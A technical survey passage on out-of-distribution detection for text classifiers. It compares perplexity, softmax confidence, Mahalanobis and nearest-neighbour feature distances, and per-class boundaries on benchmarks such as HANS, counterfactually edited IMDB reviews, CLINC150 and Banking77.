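Rules and templates can produce thousands of examples without human editors. HANS is a set of template-based inference pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. In an invented example, the premise is "The lawyer who the judge admired resigned" and the hypothesis is "The judge resigned". Classifiers often learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and HANS can be used to detect this error.

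The natural language inference (NLI) stress tests alter or imitate pairs from MNLI. Some leave the correct label unchanged, so they work more like clumsy paraphrases than counterfactual edits. One appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, one appends "and false is not true", one adds "and true is true" to the premise five times, and one misspells a word in the premise. Two other tests do affect the label. The antonym test creates a contradictory hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise with its opposite, and the numerical test requires reasoning about quantities.

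Test sets generated by rules go out of date as models improve. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 89.7% accuracy on MNLI and 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS after training on MNLI. A far larger model trained on SNLI reached 99.0% on the word-overlap part. If a detector flagged HANS pairs for classifiers this accurate, almost all the answers it rejected would be correct.

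### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write the edits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, list four requirements for them: the label must change, the text must be fluent, the change must be minimal, and the edits must vary across the dataset. They include variety because human editors tend to make the same few changes, and a classifier or detector can learn to recognise those changes instead of the meaning.

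Automatic editing by word replacement often fails the first of these. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review complaining that a film is so watered down that "it's amazing" its makers dared to call it *Wuthering Heights*. An earlier method replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive", but the review was still negative.

Large language models are more fluent, but some rewrite far too much. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) compares the models' edits of IMDB reviews with those from the experts and crowd workers. Edit size below is the number of inserted, deleted or replaced words divided by the length of the original.

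| Editor | Edit size | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Classifier gives the intended new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.16 | 51.1 | 81.2% |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 | 48.0 | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 49.1 | 94.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.37 | 33.9 | 93.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 48.6 | 95.1% |

Llama-2 made more changes than the original review had words, so its output is closer to a new review than to an edit. In the last column, the missing 14% to 19% for human edits are mostly the classifier's mistakes, because people had checked the labels of those edits. For the language models, the missing percentage also includes edits that never changed the sentiment. Heavy rewriting also raises the scores in this column because it gives the classifier more obvious cues.

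In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label edits from five open models. People agreed that the label had changed for 62% to 87% of the edited news stories, depending on the model and the prompting method, but for only 42% to 73% of the short film reviews. For SNLI pairs, the figure was always 100%. Wang and colleagues also had other language models and fine-tuned classifiers judge the edits, and even the best kind of judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was shown human-edited inference pairs with deliberately wrong labels, it agreed with the wrong label about 40% of the time.

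Later methods have improved on these, but their edits still need checking. *iFlip* (2026) revises an edit repeatedly using feedback, and people rated its output about 68% higher on average than that of two earlier methods. The earlier methods often changed only some mentions of a person or place, or inserted something that did not fit the context. In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) compared many methods and found that those best at changing the label tended to write worse text. Most of these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

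Researchers use "counterfactual" both for edits meant to change the correct label and for edits meant to change a model's prediction in order to explain it. *iFlip* makes the second kind. *AutoCAD* aims to change the correct label, but it keeps an edit only if a trained classifier predicts the intended label. This filter is sensible for making training data but harmful for testing a detector, because it removes the edits that the classifier gets wrong.

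### Two detectors on edited text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* contains the main direct test of detectors on such data. Arora and colleagues again compared RoBERTa's MSP with GPT-2's perplexity. They used IMDB as the in-distribution data for the reviews edited by crowd workers, and MNLI for the sets generated by rules. The oracle was again their bag-of-words classifier, trained on labelled in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples.

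| OOD data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB reviews | 53.5% | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| HANS | 98.3% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Antonyms | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | 27.5% | 75.8% | 99.7% |
| "And false is not true" added | 44.5% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
| "And true is true" added once | 42.4% | 61.7% | 99.8% |
| "And true is true" added five times | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
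| One misspelled word | 43.9% | 57.7% | 98.4% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on six of the eight sets. MSP scored at least 50% on every set, but exceeded 64% only on numerical reasoning. To catch 95% of the edited IMDB reviews, the MSP detector would also have to flag 82.8% of ordinary reviews and the perplexity detector 93.1%, compared with 95% for flagging at random.

The oracle's scores on the rule-made sets are near perfect mostly because the sets are so artificial. After training on a few hundred examples containing "true is true", a classifier can identify them by that phrase alone. The 98.4% for misspellings is harder to explain, because a bag-of-words classifier should learn little from random errors in one word. The two sets probably differ in some other way too.

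The oracle did poorly only on the edited reviews, and even its 77.5% there may be partly due to length. Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews to make editing easier, while the ordinary IMDB test set still contains reviews of that length. Their own check avoids this problem because every edited review is paired with an original of similar length. BERT, trained to tell edited reviews from originals, was right 77.3% of the time, and two simpler classifiers that use word counts reached 67% and 69%. On inference pairs, BERT scored 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, while always answering "edited" would score 66.7%. A detector that has never seen an edit has little chance of finding those that a classifier trained on labelled edits cannot.

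The IMDB test may also make edited reviews look slightly more familiar to the models than they would in practice. Kaushik and colleagues edited reviews from IMDB's training data, so Arora and colleagues had probably trained both of their models on the originals.

### Why the scores failed

Arora and colleagues give three explanations, and each applies to different rows of the table.

Misleading cues explain much of MSP's poor performance. A classifier trained on MNLI may have learned that shared words mean entailment, and almost every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise. The cue is at least as strong as in any training example, so the softmax probability stays high even though the cue no longer predicts the label. A low AUROC alone does not establish that this happened, because a classifier that had learned to handle HANS would also be confident. Arora and colleagues report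 no accuracy on these sets, so their figures do not show whether the classifier's confident answers were correct.

The second explanation is that the shifts are small, which mainly affects perplexity. A crowd worker who changes a few phrases in a long review leaves most of its tokens unchanged, and one changed word has little effect on the average over tokens. A four-word phrase at the end of a hypothesis also barely changes that average.

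But a small shift should leave the AUROC near 50%, and several of the scores are far below it. Repetition explains those. A language model that has just processed "and true is true" assigns a very high probability to the next copy. Suppose an ordinary pair has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. The first copy of the phrase adds four tokens at −5 each, and four more copies add 16 tokens at −0.1 each. The new average is

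$$\frac{30(-4) + 4(-5) + 16(-0.1)}{50} = -2.83$$

and the perplexity falls to about 17. The longer pair now looks much more ordinary than the pair it came from. In the antonym test, the hypothesis copies most of the premise, which has the same effect and explains the AUROC of 4.5%.

A detector that flagged low perplexity as well as high would catch the antonym pairs, but it would also flag every formulaic message that customers send, such as a standard request for a balance. A more serious consequence, which Arora and colleagues note, is that someone can get a text past a perplexity detector by deliberately adding repetition.

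HANS has just as much overlap between premise and hypothesis, yet perplexity detected it almost perfectly. Its templates produce sentences unlike anything in MNLI, which presumably outweighs the effect of the repeated words. Perplexity therefore scored 98.3% by detecting an odd style, and that success would probably disappear if the same logical traps were written in ordinary prose. The misspelled pairs fit none of the three explanations, because spelling errors should raise perplexity, not lower it.

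### Negation in sentence embeddings

A detector could also compare embeddings, the vectors that a sentence encoder produces, and flag texts that lie far from known examples. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. This method works poorly with many encoders because they give a sentence and its negation nearly the same vector.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR. Two versions of a long sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. One of these versions and its negation had a similarity of 0.98. A detector based on this measure would rank the contradiction as a closer match than the near-paraphrase.

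*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) tested sentence encoders more systematically, using pairs of sentences that differ minimally. Encoders trained on all the available sentence-pair data were insensitive to negation, and one small encoder rated negated pairs as more similar than pairs that differed by a synonym. The paper traces this to training on questions and answers. "Yes, it is open" and "no, it is not open" are both suitable answers to the same question, so training pulls both towards the question and therefore towards each other. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic, which negation does not change.

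The information is not always missing from the vector. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images to captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and in a fairly similar direction for different concepts. If the two vectors have equal length, their cosine similarity is still

$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

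A classifier that used the embedding direction associated with "not" could detect a change that barely affects cosine similarity. Training can also make the change easier to detect. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned an encoder to place negated sentences further from the original than correct paraphrases are.

These results are about negation in general-purpose encoders and offer much less evidence on antonyms. None of them measures whether an embedding distance can detect counterfactual edits among real inputs. Unlike a general encoder, a fine-tuned classifier is also trained to separate "pending" from "declined", because its training labels depend on the difference.

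### Is an edited text out-of-distribution?

Arora and colleagues count the edited IMDB reviews as a semantic shift because the editors changed the features that determine the label. The accuracy losses give this view some practical support. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 54% when workers edit the premises, the edited inputs differ from its training data in a way that affects its performance.

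Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, cite the same definitions and reach the opposite conclusion. They study methods for finding the words that drive a model's prediction, and use a language model to rewrite those words until the prediction changes. They argue that because no new class appears, the only shift of concern is in style. To detect such shifts, they compute the negative log-likelihood of 200 original sentences and flag any edited sentence that scores above the 99th percentile of those values.

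With a model fine-tuned on SST-2, this test flagged between 0.4% and 2.0% of the edited sentences, about the same as the 1% of originals that the threshold flags by design. But it also flagged at most 2.3% of sentences whose important words had been deleted or replaced with a placeholder, so this version of the test could hardly detect anything. The results with a model not fine-tuned on the task are more convincing, because the test flagged 93% to nearly 100% of the sentences with placeholders and between 1.3% and 10.9% of the edited ones. A language model therefore can't easily distinguish the edits from ordinary text, which is consistent with perplexity's 53.5% on the IMDB edits. These results don't establish whether the meaning of the edited sentences has shifted.

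Linear classifiers in Kaushik and colleagues' study treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Suppose the training data consists of 40 positive and 10 negative reviews of romances, and 10 positive and 40 negative reviews of horror films. Editors then reverse the sentiment of all 100 reviews. The edited set still has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and 50 reviews of each genre, so the distributions of the semantic feature (sentiment) and the background feature (genre) are unchanged. Only the combinations have changed, with 40 of the 50 romance reviews now negative.

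A detector that knew the proportions could rank common combinations above rare ones, and its AUROC would be 80%. The edited reviews are therefore OOD as a group, although every one of them is a kind of review that the training data contains. Arora and colleagues' framework has no place for this case, because it assumes that the semantic and background features are independent. (Their oracle could not exploit it either, since it weighs each word separately. Its 77.5% must come from something else, such as length or the editors' favourite words.)

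The case against flagging such texts is stronger if the flag is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes. A positive review of a horror film has a correct label, and a good classifier should output it. BERT trained on 19,000 reviews labelled 88.3% of the edited ones correctly, so a detector that flagged all of them would reject about seven correct answers for every mistake it caught. A perfect error detector, which flags exactly the texts this classifier gets wrong, would flag 6.8% of the original reviews and 11.7% of the edited ones. Its AUROC for telling edited reviews from originals would be about 52%, slightly worse than perplexity's score in the table above.

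When an input's correct label is a known class, a detector is useful if it flags the classifier's wrong answers. A detector with a low AUROC on edited reviews is therefore not faulty for that reason alone, and a high AUROC isn't necessarily desirable.

### Confidence and abstention under edits

The goal of selective prediction is to predict errors, and a system abstains when its confidence is low. Even in this area, very few researchers have tested minimal edits that change the label, and most of the closest evidence comes from broader collections of difficult inputs.

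*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) compared selective prediction methods on 17 datasets, covering in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial inputs for natural language inference, question answering and duplicate question detection. No method consistently beat the top softmax probability, which often did better than the more elaborate methods on adversarial inputs. The softmax probability is still not reliable, and the paper concludes that the field needs better methods.

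*Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) comes closer to testing a detector on edits. It alters multiple-choice questions and uses the model's top probability to detect the altered ones. The threshold is the average top probability on half of the questions. The model is expected to abstain on every altered question, so this test has the same problem as the IMDB test.

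*UAT-LITE* (2026) describes a way to build uncertainty into a trained network's attention and includes tests on HANS and ANLI, a set of inference pairs written to fool models. Far fewer of these pairs passed a high confidence threshold after temperature scaling, while more passed with the new method. Accepting fewer pairs helps if the classifier gets most of them wrong and hurts if it gets most of them right, so judging either result requires the accuracy on the accepted pairs.

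### A test with three kinds of edit

A better test would include edits that move a text into another known class, edits that move it out of every known class, and paraphrases that the detector should not flag. For example, a classifier might sort news into world, sport, business, and science and technology, and be given the invented headline "Club sells striker after a poor season".

| Edit | Text | Correct class | What the system should do |
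|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Striker leaves club following a bad season" | Sport | Accept |
| To a known class | "Retailer sells warehouse after a poor season" | Business | Accept a correct answer, flag a wrong one |
| Out of every class | "Gardener moves roses after a poor season" | None of the four | Flag |

Each pivot would have three edits, one of each kind. The editors should change about the same number of words in each, or a detector could succeed by measuring the size of the edit. People would then need to confirm every label, because Wang and colleagues found that language models often failed to change it. If an edit takes one to three minutes, as it did for most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, 300 pivots would require 15 to 45 hours of writing, plus time to check the labels.

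Each kind of edit also needs its own measure. For paraphrases, the measure is the share flagged at a threshold chosen on unedited texts, since a detector that reacts to unfamiliar wording will flag too many of them. For edits that move a text into another known class, it is the AUROC for separating the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, reported with the classifier's accuracy. For edits that move a text outside every known class, it is the usual AUROC for separating edited texts from unedited ones. Averaging the three would hide how the detector's performance differs between kinds of edit.

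Researchers could still adapt consistency to the whole system by counting a set as passed only if the classifier and detector together handle the pivot and all three edits correctly. A system that handles each kind of text correctly 90% of the time would pass only about 66% of the sets if its mistakes were independent.

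## Distance in the classifier's feature space

RoBERTa represents each text as 768 features, which the last layer of the bank's classifier reduces to 77 logits, one per class. The features can therefore change along at least 691 independent directions without changing any logit, and such changes don't affect MSP or energy. A detector that measures distances between feature vectors can pick them up. If the features of the mortgage question lie far from those of every training message, the detector can flag it even when the classifier is confident.

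### Class centres and nearest neighbours

The most common distance detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from a class centre relative to the usual spread of the features. The developer first runs every training text through the network and stores its features $z_i$. Averaging the features within each class $c$ gives the class centre $\mu_c$, and pooling the deviations from those centres gives one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes:

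$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score of a new text with features $z$ is the negative squared distance to the closest centre:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The last step is to choose a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of ID validation texts.

The classes share a covariance matrix because there is too little data to estimate one for each. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, and CLINC150 has only 100 training requests per class, or 15,000 when the classes are pooled.

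Nearest-neighbour detection (KNN) needs no centres or covariance. It stores the features of all the training texts, scales each vector to length 1, and scores a new text by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that $k=1$ worked best. On 20 Newsgroups, performance stayed strong until $k$ reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. Beyond that, even an in-distribution post's $k$-th neighbour has to come from another class.

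A small example with two features shows how the two methods differ. Suppose "pending card payment" has four training messages, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2), and "declined card payment" has four more, each 10 units further to the right. The centres are (2, 1) and (12, 1). Around its centre, each class has a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared horizontal gap divided by 4, plus the squared vertical gap. Three new messages arrive:

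| Message | Features | Plain distance to nearest centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 1) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| Q | (2, 4) | 3 | 9 | 2.83 |
| R | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |

P and Q are equally far from the centre, but known messages often vary horizontally and rarely vertically, so Q is the more suspicious of the two. Both methods rank it that way. (The last column skips the scaling to length 1, to keep the numbers simple.)

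Mahalanobis distance and KNN give different results for R. R is exactly at the centre of its class, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, yet no training message is nearby. This can happen when customers word the same request in two quite different ways and the centre falls between the two groups of messages. Each training message is 2 units from its nearest neighbour, so a KNN threshold of 2 would flag R as well as Q.

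### New classes and changes of source

The features can come from the fine-tuned classifier or from the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues compared the two on eight pairs of datasets. Four pairs test new classes, using News Category, AG News, ROSTD and CLINC150. The other four test background shifts between datasets with the same labels. They pair SST-2 with IMDB for sentiment and Twitter comments with Wikipedia comments for toxicity, and each dataset serves once as the ID data. The table gives averages over five random seeds. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts accepted.

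| Score | New classes, AUROC / FPR95 | Background shifts, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 88.5% / 33.9% | 72.3% / 81.0% |
| KNN, fine-tuned features | 89.5% / 32.8% | 72.6% / 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained features | 74.2% / 70.7% | 93.3% / 29.9% |
| KNN, pre-trained features | 78.7% / 63.9% | 92.7% / 28.7% |
| MSP | 77.8% / 56.9% | 65.5% / 88.9% |
| Perplexity | 61.0% / 93.4% | 74.3% / 65.8% |

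Fine-tuned features are clearly better for detecting new classes, and pre-trained features are clearly better for detecting background shifts. The choice of features matters far more than the choice between Mahalanobis distance and KNN. The same pattern appeared with BERT and with a RoBERTa model about three times the size of the original. The larger RoBERTa was no better at detecting new classes.

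The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the FPR95 figures for new classes:

| Known data | MSP | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | KNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 51.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| CLINC150 | 19.1% | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| News Category | 72.2% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| AG News | 85.1% | 64.1% | 60.6% |

More than half of Mahalanobis distance's 23-point average lead over MSP comes from ROSTD. On CLINC150 the lead is about seven points. On both news datasets, the distance detectors beat MSP but still accept more than half of the stories from new classes. The two easier datasets, ROSTD and CLINC150, contain sentences that people wrote to be out of scope, while the new classes in the news datasets are held-out neighbouring sections of the same source. A bank that expects questions about products similar to its own should probably plan for results closer to those on the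 news datasets.

### "Near perfect" detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues claim in their paper's title that pre-trained language models are near perfect for out-of-domain detection, which seems to contradict these results. In seven of their tests, the ID texts are posts from 20 Newsgroups and the OOD texts come from another dataset. With features from a RoBERTa model that wasn't trained on the task, KNN had an AUROC of 98.8% against IMDB reviews and 100%, after rounding, against the other six datasets. Fine-tuning made detection worse. Against RTE, a set of sentence pairs, the detector accepted none of the OOD texts at the 95% setting with the pre-trained features, but 24.8% with features from the best fine-tuned version.

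They label these seven pairs "semantic shift", because the datasets have different classes. But the datasets also differ in length, style and source, which is exactly what pre-trained features detect well. When Uppaal and colleagues held out classes from News Category, so that only the class differed, the result reversed:

| Features | AUROC, KNN | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
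| Pre-trained | 81.6% | 55.0% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuned for 10 epochs | 92.5% | 87.7% | 46.5% |

The two papers therefore agree that pre-trained features are near perfect for recognising text from a different source but poor for recognising a new class from the same source.

The 92.5% is also well above the 80.1% that Baran and colleagues measured for KNN on held-out News Category headlines. Uppaal and colleagues kept similar sections, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split, and Baran and colleagues merged similar sections. The difference therefore probably comes from which classes were known and how many examples each had, since Uppaal and colleagues sampled the sections more evenly. This is another reason not to compare detectors across papers.

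Fine-tuning improves the detection of new classes mostly in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), when KNN's AUROC on the held-out headlines rose from 81.6% to 92.7%. It peaked at 93.4% after three epochs, then fell slightly. Accuracy on the known classes kept rising, from 74.5% after one epoch to 89.0% after ten. Detection of other datasets mostly declined over the same period, so Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early. Few developers who need to detect new classes would accept this, because it would raise AUROC by about one point and lower accuracy by about five.

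### What fine-tuning erases

The average angle between the centres of the News Category classes rose from 3 degrees before fine-tuning to 89 degrees after one epoch. The pre-trained model had put all the headlines into one tight cluster. This cluster is separate from the film reviews but includes headlines from both old and new sections. Fine-tuning splits it by class. Headlines from new sections then tend to fall between the class clusters, where a distance score can detect them. Film reviews also fall there, although they were much further away before fine-tuning.

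Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning also removes general linguistic information that does not help with the task. They saved copies of RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on SST-2, then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recover two properties from each copy's features: the length of a sentence and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, neither of which helps much in predicting sentiment. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on sentiment rose, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as those in SST-2, so losing information about length would reduce detection performance especially on this pair of datasets.

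That is a correlation, so they also tried to preserve the original features during training. One method trains only the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. It cut the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it on new classes from 33.9% to 41.6%. Two milder methods lowered the background figure by less than five points and slightly improved detection of new classes. All three methods lowered the background figure, as the explanation predicts, but none came close to the 29.9% of the original features. Either the methods preserved only a little of the information that is normally lost, or something else contributes to the loss.

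Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this erasure. They divide an input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, such as the properties that mark an image as an X-ray, and assume that the two are independent. They model training as a search for features $z$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises features for keeping information about the input, and the second rewards them for predicting the label. If all the training data comes from one domain, the domain features say nothing about the label and only add to the penalty. The theorem is that the best $z$ that still predicts the labels then satisfies $I(x_d; z) = 0$, which the researchers call domain feature collapse.

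In practice, training minimises the classification loss and has no explicit penalty for keeping extra information, so complete collapse is an idealised limit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the probes' accuracy declined gradually. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they never measured $I(x_d; z)$ directly. They inferred how much domain information remained from how well detectors performed, and a detector can perform badly for other reasons.

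Their experiments cover eleven image datasets, each from a single domain such as tissue samples, satellite photographs or playing cards. On average, KNN on pre-trained features accepted 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of those from held-out classes. Mahalanobis distance with a fine-tuned network accepted 16.2% and 59.9%, respectively. These averages exclude a dataset of rocks, which behaved differently. The trade-off seen in text therefore appears in images too.

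### Using both kinds of features

For a bank, some of this loss may be harmless, because a detector that no longer reacts to style raises fewer false alarms on messages the classifier can handle. Chen and colleagues, more cautiously, argue that accuracy often drops on texts in an unfamiliar style and that rejecting them is sensible when mistakes have serious consequences.

The loss matters more for text that is both foreign and unanswerable, such as the soup recipe. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and six unrelated datasets as OOD, a detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted 15.8% of the OOD texts as ID with fine-tuned features and 0.01% with pre-trained ones. A developer who wants to detect both recipes and mortgage questions has a reason to use both sets of features.

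Chen and colleagues' combined score, GNOME, does this by averaging the two Mahalanobis distances. The distances are on different scales, so GNOME first subtracts from each its mean $m$ on ID validation texts and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

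GNOME's FPR95 was 36.1% on new classes and 36.9% on background shifts. Neither was lower than the FPR95 of the better single set of features, but GNOME's average over all eight pairs, 36.5%, was the lowest of any method tested. On unrelated datasets, where both class and background change, GNOME accepted 13.0% of OOD texts, compared with 17.9% for pre-trained features alone.

Averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only one set of features. Suppose the mortgage question's distance is four standard deviations above the mean in the fine-tuned features and at the mean in the pre-trained ones. GNOME's average of the two standardized distances is 2. If the two distances vary independently among ordinary messages, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the question is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.

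GNOME also requires running two networks on every text. A developer who cares only about new classes could use that computation better by adding the Mahalanobis scores of two classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds. This lowered FPR95 on new classes to 30.8%, about five points below GNOME's, but did not improve detection of background shifts.

Yang and colleagues apply the two sets of features one after the other. A filter first computes each input's distance to the 50th nearest training image in pre-trained features and rejects the input if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data. A second detector then checks the remaining inputs using the fine-tuned features. With KNN as the second detector, adding the filter cut the share of images from other domains that were accepted from 25.8% to 2.5%, and left the figure for held-out classes unchanged at about 64%.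 This avoids the dilution but adds about one false alarm per hundred ordinary inputs. The filter also depends on clean training data. The rock images included outliers such as a marble countertop, which raised the threshold so much that more than half of the images from other domains still passed. The tests used only images, but nothing in the filter is specific to them.

### Features that never had to separate the new class

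The filter did not help with held-out classes, which points to a limit that no combination of scores from the same features can remove. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

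The bank's classifier may treat the question about a pending mortgage payment in the same way, because it may never need to tell a mortgage from a card to separate its 77 classes. Its features may retain some of the difference from pre-training, which is one reason a distance score can succeed where the logits fail. If the features have lost the difference, a distance score cannot recover it.

Overlap also makes distance less useful for detecting counterfactual edits. When "pending" becomes "declined", a good classifier moves the message from one class cluster to the other. Its distance to the nearest centre stays small, so the detector correctly accepts it. If the classifier ignores the changed word, the features barely move and the distance is again small, so the detector accepts a wrong prediction. Distance to the nearest known class can reveal only edits that leave a message between clusters.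 None of these benchmarks includes such edits, so how often that happens is unknown.

A detector can also miss new inputs when the features do contain the difference, because the distance includes hundreds of unrelated directions. After scaling by the covariance, each of the 768 directions contributes about 1 to the squared distance of an ordinary text. If the directions are independent and normally distributed, the total averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. If a new class differs from the known ones by five standard deviations in a single direction, that adds 25 to the total, less than one standard deviation of the total, and the AUROC is only about 67%. A detector that used just ten directions, including that one, would reach about 99%.

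Li and colleagues measured this effect in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. When they used the OOD images themselves to choose the most useful directions, which no deployed detector could do, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose one set for all OOD data, and the ID data alone does not identify the right ones. Scaling by the covariance is not reliable either. These researchers improved detection by deliberately worsening the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance, moving its covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions equally.

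To estimate how much error comes from overlap, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and treated its remaining error as irreducible. This slightly overstates the irreducible error, since a curved boundary might separate the features better than a linear classifier's flat one. Better features reduce the error slowly, and it was still above 5% on new classes that resemble the known ones, even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. These measurements are all on images, but the high error rates on AG News and News Category are what one would expect if text classifiers had the same two problems.

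### Boundaries for each class

The detectors described so far apply one threshold to every class, although some classes are broader than others. Detectors for requests to digital assistants often learn a separate boundary for each class instead. One such detector, ADB, gives every class a centre and a radius, and flags any text that falls outside all of the spheres.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) uses two centres per class, which deals with cases like message R. Its features come from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters that receives no training on the task. The method splits each class into two clusters and gives each cluster a radius

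$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's training texts to its centre. It divides a new text's distance to each centre by that centre's radius and flags the text if even the smallest ratio is above 1. A separate classifier then labels the accepted texts.

The table shows F1 on Banking77. DA-ADB is an improved version of ADB. The column for flagging everything assumes classes of equal size.

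| Classes known | Unknown class: flag everything | Unknown class: DA-ADB | Unknown class: two centres | Known classes: DA-ADB | Known classes: two centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 86.6% | 94.0% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 67% | 79.9% | 88.2% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 75% | 40% | 69.4% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 70.3% |

The new method is clearly best at finding unknown requests, especially when most classes are known. It had the highest F1 on the unknown class in every test on CLINC150 and StackOverflow. But its F1 on known classes was usually lower, and its overall accuracy was the best only when 25% of the classes were known. The paper attributes this to the classifier that labels the accepted texts, but the boundary may also contribute. With $\lambda = 1$, the setting for Banking77, about 16% of training texts would lie outside their own cluster's radius if the distances were normally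 distributed, though some of them might still fall within a neighbouring cluster's radius. The researchers also used some out-of-scope examples to choose $\lambda$, an advantage that Mahalanobis distance and KNN did not have in the earlier benchmarks.

These results complicate the rule that pre-trained features are weak on new classes, since MiniLM was not fine-tuned either. The way the features were made may matter more. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a single marker token at the start of each text, which RoBERTa's pre-training does little to turn into a summary of the text. When they instead averaged the features of all tokens from the first and last layers, the FPR95 of pre-trained features on new classes fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, still above the 33.9% of fine-tuned ones. A sentence encoder such as MiniLM is better suited still, because its developers trained it to place sentences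 with similar meanings close together. Model size seems to matter less, since replacing MiniLM with a text-generating model six times as large lowered the F1 on unknown Banking77 requests from 88.2% to 77.6% when half the classes were known.

### Distance to a different answer

A detector can also measure how far a text's features would have to move to change the classifier's prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) averages this distance over every class other than the predicted one, then divides by the distance from the features to the mean of the training data. A low score marks the input as OOD. A "counterfactual" here is a point in feature space with a different predicted class, often the nearest training example that the network assigns to that class, rather than an edited input whose correct label has changed.

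They tested the method only on images. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data, it accepted an average of 13.8% of OOD images from other datasets, including house numbers and textures. The best of eight older methods accepted 50.5%. On SSB-hard, whose new classes were chosen to resemble the known ones, the method accepted 73.6% of OOD images, more than MSP's 66.1%. Its AUROC there was 80.6%, compared with 80.3% for MSP.

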